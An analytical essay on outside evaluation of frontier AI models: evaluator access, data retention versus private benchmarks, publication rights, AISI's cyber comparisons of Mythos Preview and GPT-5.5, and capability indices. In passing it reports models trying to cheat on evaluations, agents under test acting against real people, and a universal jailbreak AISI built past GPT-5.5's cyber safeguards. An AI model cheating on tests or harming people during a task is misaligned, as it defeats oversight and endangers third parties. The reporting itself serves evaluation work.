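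The EU Code requires its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their interpretation, since the Code doesn't specify which methods each standard involves. If they are right, a developer could meet the first standard with black-box access and fairly little information. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access" and is similarly vague about what that includes, though it describes 20 business days as often necessary for substantially new systems.

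Developers have real reasons to limit access. Testers can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and with enough white-box access they might recover some of its weights. A dishonest tester could use an unfiltered model to plan a cyberattack, and any tester could leak ways to get past the filters. Evaluators who work with several labs may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Outside testing also takes staff time, which is presumably scarcest just before a launch, and a long evaluation can delay the release.

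Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of these problems by borrowing from other industries, for example with accounts that expire automatically, on-site review rooms, nondisclosure agreements and a dedicated liaison. Their argument is fairly convincing on leaks, because a tester can use many grey-box methods through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It's less convincing on delay, because a lab that expects a competitor to launch next week loses something by waiting, even if it has a liaison. Neither leaks nor delay is much of a reason to withhold which checkpoint a tester used and for how many days.

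### Who keeps the test questions

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, the model works out the rule behind a visual puzzle, and in the third it learns to play a game by acting in it. The scores mean little if a model has already seen the answers in training, so ARC Prize publishes only some of the tasks.

ARC Prize tests leading commercial models on a set of questions it calls "semi-private" because each test sends them to a developer's servers. It therefore requires every company whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention, which means not storing prompts or answers. Some questions may leak anyway, so ARC Prize replaces the benchmark about once a year. It also watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap can mean that models have been exposed to the semi-private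 ones.

Anthropic ended zero data retention for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, the day it launched Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30-day retention for Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic argues that a filter that checks each prompt separately could miss some misuse, such as hundreds of small variations on one forbidden request.

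By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored prompts. A small group of approved reviewers can look at material that automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is flagged or the law requires the company to keep it. The exception for flagged data is awkward for benchmark makers, because questions about viruses or software exploits are among the most likely to be flagged.

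According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize said it would post verified results if it could test Fable 5 without handing over its questions. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission, so the risk to the questions may have been small. But ARC Prize couldn't check that, and a leak would have damaged its comparisons for every later model. Making an exception for one lab would also have been unfair to the others. METR has the same requirement for its private tasks, so its tests faced a similar problem.

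ARC Prize eventually tested the model. Its *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. The entry is dated June 9, the model's release date, and doesn't include when the test took place or on what terms. ARC Prize's policy still requires zero retention, so Anthropic probably granted it.

Anthropic relaxed the rule for some customers by then or soon afterwards. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until a new monitoring system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to complaints from businesses, especially in regulated industries, and noted that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of the models.

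The offer covers the Fable models but not Mythos, so that headline goes too far. The offer also wasn't designed for evaluators. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits it to customers' "own internal business applications", which doesn't fit a benchmark run for publication well. Anthropic can also withdraw the arrangement, and an evaluator who wants to test the next Fable model on private questions may have to negotiate again.

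Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, was not on Anthropic's list of covered models, so the retention rule didn't apply, but ARC Prize had little time to test it. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at max effort. The model also set a record of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize ran that test only at high effort because of "the short testing window".

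The best listed ARC-AGI-3 score for the GPT-5.6 family, released two weeks earlier, was 7.78%, about 22 points below Opus 5's. Opus 5's lead is hardly in doubt, but its size at max effort is unknown because that run is missing. Max effort added 2.1 points to the high-effort score on ARC-AGI-2 and nothing on ARC-AGI-1, but extra reasoning may have a quite different effect on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games.

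### The mutual-privacy problem

The dispute over Fable 5 is one case of a wider problem. A developer wants to keep its weights secret, and an evaluator wants to keep its questions secret. To test the model, the evaluator must either send its questions to the developer's servers or get the weights and run the model on its own machines. Downloadable models such as Reflection AI's Beam avoid this problem because the developer has already released the weights.

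Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer receives the questions but promises not to keep them, and the evaluator has to trust that promise. Charnock and colleagues mention two technical methods that could reduce the need for trust.

One privacy tool is the secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The developer would load the encrypted model into it, the evaluator would load the encrypted questions, and only the agreed results would come out. In principle, this protects both the model and the questions. Current versions need all parties online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

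The other is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular set of answers while keeping the weights secret. This would be valuable for comparisons, since it could show that the model an evaluator tested was the one the developer later released. The proof doesn't by itself hide the questions from the developer, who still has to run the model on them, so ARC Prize's objection would remain.

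The AI companies are working on a more modest solution for their business customers. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the stored prompts in cloud storage they control, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search the prompts for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from fall 2026. Willing reports that OpenAI announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August.

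Evaluators could benefit from both, since a benchmark maker would keep custody of its questions. Anthropic's automated monitoring would still process those questions, so the evaluator would have to accept that or ask for an exemption. Testing can also look like misuse. METR attempts each task six times, and some of the tasks involve cybersecurity, so its testing may look to a monitoring system like a person repeatedly trying to get a forbidden answer.

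### Who decides on publication

METR tested Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says its informal understanding was that the review was a check for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had disclosed the same approval requirement.

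OpenAI's approval right came with access to incidents and other sensitive details that METR could not otherwise have seen, and METR considers it very reasonable for a developer to check that a report doesn't reveal them by accident. An evaluator can keep complete freedom to publish by refusing all confidential information, but then it knows less about the model. The arrangement would be stronger if the contract limited OpenAI's veto to confidential facts, as the informal understanding did.

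ARC Prize keeps more control over publication than METR does. When it tests a model before release, it publishes the results within 30 days of the public launch, and sponsors can't impose a longer delay. Its funding creates a possible conflict of interest, since AI labs are among its donors and it announced five of them as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. But it discloses its donors, requires staff with a personal interest in a lab to withdraw from decisions about that lab, and has three outside academics review its methods, though not each result. ARC Prize can set firmer rules partly because it needs much less from the developer. It sends puzzles and marks the answers, and doesn't have to ask about internal incidents.

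Artificial Analysis, which ranked Fable 5 first on launch day, has said that it "supported" the developer with evaluation before a release. This indicates that the developer supplied the model early and Artificial Analysis ran its own benchmarks on it. The results are better evidence than a launch table because the same outside group also tests rival models. But it is unclear from "supported" whether the developer paid for the work, saw the scores in advance or could have stopped their publication. A developer that expects a poor result can also withhold early access, leaving the tester with nothing to publish on launch day.

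METR's usual policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, because Anthropic announced the model but never made it generally available. If METR tests a model that a lab neither announces nor releases, the policy sets no deadline for disclosing the result.

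## Government tests that compare restricted and public models

In April and May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the same cybersecurity tests, with the same token limits, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only invited organisations could use, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which any customer could buy. AISI had access to both models and chose the tasks. Neither developer was well placed to make this comparison. Anthropic took most of the rival scores in its launch table from tests run by others, and OpenAI was not among the named partners with access to Mythos Preview.

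### How AISI set up the tests

AISI's testing included 95 security exercises at four levels of difficulty. In each one, a model has to find and use a weakness in a practice system to reach a hidden piece of text. On the two harder levels, AISI averaged five attempts per exercise and allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

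AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a model must complete 32 steps in sequence to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent in the original tests as a standard ReAct agent with ordinary security tools. METR used a similar ReAct agent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

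The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. These limits matter less for comparing two models, since both faced the same easy conditions, but the models might still rank differently on a defended network.

The token limit can determine the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. Equal token limits don't mean equal cost, though. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* put GPT-5.5's price per token at about a quarter to a fifth of Mythos Preview's, so a buyer with a fixed budget could afford several times as many attempts with GPT-5.5.

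AISI also avoided most of the scoring problems that refusals cause. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 states that AISI received a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. AISI's staff read the records of runs by hand before publishing capability results. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked had tried to cheat, but that to the best of AISI's knowledge none had succeeded in the results it published.

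### The results from April to May

Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert exercises and was the first model to complete the simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it got through 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Point Estimate notes that Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt, so the gap between the two models was smaller than their completion records suggest.

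OpenAI included AISI's early results in the GPT-5.5 system card, and AISI published its own report on April 30. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the scores from that report. On May 13, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

| Results published | Model | Expert exercises | Simulation completed |
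|---|---|---|---|
| April, AISI's first report | Mythos Preview | 73% | 3 of 10 |
| April, OpenAI's system card | GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 1 of 10 |
| April 30 | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| April 30 | Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| May 13 | GPT-5.5 | — | 3 of 10 |
| May 13 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | — | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's count rose from one to two to three over about three weeks. The May report doesn't explain the increase, and it is unclear whether AISI ran ten new attempts each time, so a combined total of the three results would be unreliable.

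### Why Mythos Preview's expert score changed

Mythos Preview's expert score fell from 73% in AISI's first report to 68.6% in the April 30 report. This reverses the ranking, because GPT-5.5's 71.4% is 1.6 points below the older score and 2.8 points above the newer one.

AISI's May report covers both models but gives no reason for the drop. The newer checkpoint cannot be the cause, because AISI states that its previous reports had all used an older one. AISI may have repeated some attempts, changed the exercises or marked some answers differently. It revises the suite from time to time, and by July the suite had grown from 95 exercises to 96.

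The scores and margins of error in OpenAI's system card are consistent with 21 expert exercises attempted five times each, or 105 attempts. On that basis, Mythos Preview's 68.6% is 72 successes and GPT-5.5's 71.4% is 75, a difference of three. If the first report used the same number of exercises, Mythos Preview's earlier 73% was 77 successes, so its score fell by about five successes.

Chance could explain differences this small. The system card gives GPT-5.5's score of 66.7% a margin of error of 15.9 points either way, mostly because 21 exercises are a small sample of what an expert might do. More attempts at the same exercises would narrow the margin only a little. Comparing the two models exercise by exercise would help more, because some exercises are hard for every model, but that requires each model's results on each exercise.

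### What ten attempts can establish

The simulation results are even less certain. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates reasonably consistent with a result, runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and from about 3% to 56% for 2 in 10. These ranges largely overlap, so the April results don't establish which model was better at the simulation.

The May results look more decisive, with 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Fisher's exact test shows how often luck alone would produce such a gap. The two models had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally good, those nine successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts, and the chance that exactly k of them belong to Mythos Preview would be:

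P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities for six or more gives 0.185. A gap at least as large in GPT-5.5's favour is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. This means that two equally good models with nine successes between them would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. A model would need 9 of 10 against a rival's 3 of 10 for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

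The newer checkpoint also completed a second AISI simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it. GPT-5.5 failed all ten of its attempts, and the difference between the two models gives p = 0.21. An exact test that combines both simulations, comparing the models only within each one, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint was therefore probably better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of work, but the evidence is weaker than "twice as many successes" suggests.

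More attempts would settle the question. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need about 42 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If they were 30% and 20%, it would need about 290. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 42 attempts would cost about $3,600 and 290 about $25,000. Mythos Preview's tokens cost more, but a government could still afford the tests. Staff time is probably the tighter limit, since people have to check the records for cheating.

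Average progress is a useful second measure because it also counts attempts that fail partway. On AISI's April 30 chart, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps with 100 million tokens. The April evidence therefore supports calling those two versions roughly equal, even though Mythos Preview completed one more attempt.

### A public model catches up within weeks

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated it would take another developer six to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities similar to those of its restricted model, Mythos Preview. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI published its comparison a week after that. The main practical difference, which Willison (2026) pointed out the same day, was that people could already use GPT-5.5.

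But the public version of GPT-5.5 differed somewhat from what AISI had tested. OpenAI put strict safeguards on it and gave versions with fewer restrictions only to vetted defenders. So GPT-5.5 was generally available, but some of the cyber abilities AISI measured were officially restricted, much like those of Mythos Preview.

The Decoder reports that before launch, AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got past those safeguards on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The public may therefore have had access to more of the ability AISI tested in GPT-5.5 than OpenAI intended, though nobody outside the company could say how much more.

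### A newer checkpoint under the same name

The case for a tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also depended on which version of Mythos Preview was tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint from a much stronger "April" version, which Project Glasswing members received on April 7. Some outside tests, including AISI's first round, used the early checkpoint. According to Epoch AI, that checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, but AISI's later test of the April version no longer showed a near tie.

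If Epoch AI is right about the dates, Glasswing members already had the stronger model when AISI published its first results. After GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, outsiders spent nearly three weeks comparing it with a version of Anthropic's model that those members weren't using. This could happen without Anthropic updating the partners' model, because AISI tested one checkpoint before the release and Anthropic released another under the same name.

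In early May, Point Estimate's analysis called the two models "essentially tied" on every comparable cyber test, a fair conclusion from the figures then available. On May 13, the day AISI published the 6 of 10 result, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) also described the models as comparable and linked to AISI's earlier evaluation. A reader who saw both claims that day could reasonably have assumed that they concerned the same Mythos Preview.

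AISI correctly noted in its May report that later versions of a model can change estimates of the frontier without any new release. A checkpoint identifier beside each score would have made the change much easier to follow. Outsiders couldn't rerun the tests, so they had to wait for AISI to get the newer checkpoint and publish its results.

### The evidence that Mythos was ahead at exploits

Schneier's headline is about finding vulnerabilities, but an attacker also has to develop an exploit, a way to use a known flaw to make the software misbehave. Epoch AI treats these as separate skills and concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Its index of about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits, put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

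Epoch AI and Point Estimate disagree partly about which tests can still separate strong models. On CyberGym, where a model has to trigger a described flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Point Estimate regarded this as the best evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that further ability barely raises CyberGym scores, because some descriptions are too vague and the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Epoch AI found wider gaps on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer tests where scores have more room to rise.

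Epoch AI has the better argument, since a small gap on a saturated test is weak evidence that two models are equal. But "much better" may be a little too strong, because the 90% intervals around Epoch AI's two estimates overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5). AISI's simulations also contributed to Mythos Preview's high position on the index, so the index doesn't independently confirm AISI's results.

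The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Glasswing members reported many more serious vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview arrived, but they also had usage credits from Anthropic to spend on the search. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

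Even Mythos Preview's lead in exploits may not have lasted the six months Anthropic expected. In late June, less than three months after Anthropic announced the model, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with it on ExploitBench.

### What CAISI publishes about American models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GPT-5.5 before its release, with the same two kinds of checkpoint AISI received. OpenAI's system card reports CAISI's findings without scores. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on security exercises and on finding vulnerabilities, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tried the model themselves. The card doesn't compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview on CAISI's tests, although it does report how GPT-5.5 compared with all the other models AISI had tested.

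CAISI publishes much more about Chinese models. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese systems and publish the results, according to a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. American models appear in these reports as points of comparison. In CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, the older American models GPT-5 and Opus 4 still did better on cyber and software tasks.

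Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI put the same model about five months behind on its security exercises, where it performed much like Claude Opus 4.5. The two figures are compatible because CAISI's covers overall capability and AISI's covers only cybersecurity. AISI also found V4 Pro further behind on The Last Ones than on the shorter exercises.

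In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release that month. They disabled the safeguards on the American models so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". On ExploitBench, it achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

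CAISI combined the leading American models into one average without naming them, so readers can't use these results to compare Anthropic with OpenAI. It also says that four "publicly released" closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. If that phrase excludes Mythos Preview, a public model had matched the newer checkpoint's result by July. But CAISI may have used the phrase loosely, and the 6 of 10 may be Mythos Preview's own score. Readers can't tell which without the models' names.

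CAISI may have good reasons for withholding the names. Developers could be less willing to hand over models with the safeguards removed if the government then ranked them publicly, and a detailed list would show attackers which model to try to steal or jailbreak. AISI still named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, though its reports don't always cover more than one lab either.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in which agents under test acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the start of October. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models succeeded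 in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. All three are OpenAI models. AISI expects to test other labs' models later. Until then, the result is good evidence of OpenAI's progress but not of a lead over Anthropic or Google.

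## Estimating overall capability from incomplete scores

Unlike AISI, most readers can't run two labs' models on the same tasks. They have only launch tables that overlap on a few rows. A capability index is meant to produce a single comparison from such incomplete results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and some DeepMind staff helped write the paper, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

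### How the index fills in a missing score

The index borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. That paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

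Here C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other ECI score is relative to those two.

Two of the benchmarks make a convenient example. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Suppose that a lab reports 69% on WeirdML for a new model and nothing on ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for capability gives:

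C_m = D_b + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a_b = 145.4 + 0.80 / 0.08 = 155.4

Putting 155.4 back into the formula with ARC-AGI's slope gives a predicted score of 89% on the missing test. This works because other models were evaluated on both tests, so Epoch AI can estimate the difficulties and slopes.

The real calculation fits every model and benchmark at once and gives each model a score and a 90% interval. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. Mythos Preview's 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, for example, would not count towards the four.

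### What a restricted release does to the estimate

The method is safest when scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done. That is a poor assumption when only the developer can run the tests and it also decides which results to publish. Suppose the lab in the example did run ARC-AGI, scored 60%, and did not publish the result. The table shows the estimates with and without that score. The last row uses least squares, the method Epoch AI used until late 2026, and holds the difficulties and slopes fixed.

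| Scores included | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| WeirdML only (69%) | 155.4 |
| ARC-AGI only (60%) | 147.3 |
| Both | 148.4 |

Leaving out the weak result raises the estimate by seven points. The combined estimate is close to the ARC-AGI estimate because ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, which gives it more influence.

Omitting a low score has less effect when a model has more scores. If a model has n scores of equal weight, and one implies a capability k points below the average of the others, omitting it raises the estimate by k/n. With ten scores and one that is eight points low, the gain is 0.8 points, which is close to the one-point margin by which Fable 5 took first place on the index in June. The interval doesn't cover this kind of error, because the fit uses only the available scores and has no term for why others are missing.

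The choice of tests matters more when a model's abilities are uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra an overall ECI of 166, but 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Someone who had seen only Astra's mathematics results would have overestimated its overall score by four points. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that one axis is too few to describe such differences, and fits four skills instead.

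Epoch AI can run some of the missing tests itself if a model is public. Its coverage isn't random either, because it prioritizes frontier models and has less complete results for small ones, according to a comment on its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. But it doesn't choose tests to make one lab look good. If a model is restricted, Epoch AI can't fill the gaps unless the developer gives it access.

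Differences in test settings also distort the estimate. If a better harness raised the WeirdML score from 69% to 73%, the estimate based on that test alone would rise by 2.4 points. The same gain on ARC-AGI, from 60% to 64%, would add only 0.8 points, because ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench score differed by almost seven percentage points between two harnesses, so errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an article about the paper, lists a way to make scores properly comparable as future work.

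A comparison between labs also needs enough shared results to connect them. If a lab runs only its own models on its own private benchmarks, adding ten points to every capability C_m and every difficulty D_b in that group leaves each difference C_m − D_b, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. The private results therefore can't show where the lab's models stand relative to other labs' models. That requires shared tests, and if there are only a few, one unusual harness can shift the capability estimates for all of the lab's models up or down.

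### Anthropic's own index

The main difficulty with the index that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview is that its internal and external data are only sparsely connected, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. According to a third-party page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic started from Epoch AI's code, used data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and drew on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Point Estimate found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the public index but only about 152.5 on Anthropic's.

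Anthropic presented the scores in a chart, so outsiders had to read the values off it. The chart put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend in earlier models. Anthropic had mistakenly set a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, instead of the earlier model of the same name that Epoch AI uses. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, notes that Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

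The chart is decent evidence of progress within Anthropic, though the company may have optimised its models for its internal tests. It is much weaker evidence about the frontier because it shows only Claude models. Part of a jump above Anthropic's trend could be Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

Point Estimate tried to place Mythos Preview on the public ECI scale, using Epoch AI's code and the benchmarks that appeared in both the index and the system card. This gave a score of 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend across all labs, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with the harder SWE-bench Pro, and adding a few other tests, gave 161.5 and a lead of two months, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months. Without SWE-bench Pro, the second score would have been 0.9 points lower.

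Replacing SWE-bench Verified was justified. OpenAI had audited 138 of its 500 problems and found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). A model could fairly solve at most the other 418, or 83.6% of the test. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. Point Estimate suggests memorisation as the cause, though Anthropic had rejected that as the main explanation for the model's improvement.

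Some useful scores were missing. The system card had no results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score for GPT-5.5 but no score on the olympiad where Mythos Preview had done well. There is no sign that either company was hiding a bad result. Although the estimate of one to two months depends on which tests Anthropic published, it is still more useful for comparing labs than Anthropic's estimate of five to seven months.

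### From an index score to an 87-hour task

Some outsiders used Anthropic's chart to predict Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon before METR published an estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Anthropic's estimates of how much progress had accelerated. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the acceleration began with Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year if it began with Opus 4.6.

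The article used the steeper estimate. At that pace, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview contained about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. Time horizons had been doubling roughly every three months, which makes 2.86 doublings, and Opus 4.6 started from about 12 hours:

12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

The result is very sensitive to the estimated gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The article reads the chart as showing a gap of about eight points. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, that is six months of progress, which gives 49 hours. Using Point Estimate's figures on the public scale, the gap is only 5.2 to 6.3 points, and the same calculation gives about 30 to 37 hours.

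*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used a simpler method, fitting a line relating the logarithm of earlier models' time horizons to their scores on Anthropic's index. It predicted a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, and 5.5 hours for tasks the model completes 80% of the time.

The 40-hour prediction falls within the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours that METR later reported, and the 87-hour prediction falls well outside it. This comparison is an imperfect test because METR had an early checkpoint and its longest task takes a person 30 hours, so it could hardly have confirmed either number. The 5.5-hour prediction is easier to check because METR has many tasks of that length.

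Still, the estimate of 87 hours was probably too high. The article warned against putting much confidence in its extrapolations and described Mythos Preview as a likely outlier. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's cyber index uses a modified version of the same method. It put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. A month before the index came out, Point Estimate pooled the cyber results then available and got the reverse order, with Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead.

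Much of the disagreement comes from which tests each analysis included. Epoch AI attributes a lot of Mythos Preview's jump to ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's test of attacks on blockchain contracts. Of these, Point Estimate's analysis included only the simulated networks. It also pooled tests of the early checkpoint, while Epoch AI gave the April version a separate entry.

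Epoch AI had to make several judgments to put the scores on one scale. ExploitGym estimated that 60–70% of its flaws could be fully exploited, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, and found that any limit of 50% or more gave similar results. It read some of AISI's scores off charts. It inferred Mythos Preview's 100% on SCONE-Bench from a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested, which is much harder to check than a table of runs.

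Missing scores didn't always help Anthropic. Epoch AI had to leave out the April version's success on AISI's industrial control simulation because the index needs the average number of steps completed, which AISI had not published. Including the result would probably have raised Mythos Preview's position.

CyScenarioBench has since become a weaker basis for comparing labs. In June, the company that makes it confirmed to Epoch AI that different labs' scores were comparable. By November, Anthropic was warning in a table that the labs' scores came from different tasks. If an index still treated the scores as coming from one benchmark, differences in tasks would appear as differences in capability.

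Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a newer version of the index that adds 34 cyber benchmarks. The method fits the cyber and general benchmarks together, then re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. It rescales the results so that cyber capability rises at the same overall pace as general capability, so the index can't show whether cyber skills are improving faster than other skills over the long run. It can still show a single jump, such as the one Epoch AI claimed for Mythos Preview.

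### Fable 5's one-point lead and the November scores

Claude Fable 5 entered the general index at 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani reported that it ranked first of 198 models, and that no Anthropic model had led since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 was 156 to 169, and Epoch stopped testing the model when access to it ended.

The interval is too wide to support much of a claim that Fable 5 leads, so a better headline would have been "Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are about level." If the errors were roughly normal, the chance that Fable 5 was really ahead was about 60%, and less after accounting for the uncertainty in GPT-5.5 Pro's score. More tests might have narrowed the interval, but nobody outside Anthropic could run them until July.

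In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced Epoch AI's switch to Bayesian statistics in *The Epoch Brief*. This method can estimate the probability that one model is better than another. They estimated a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

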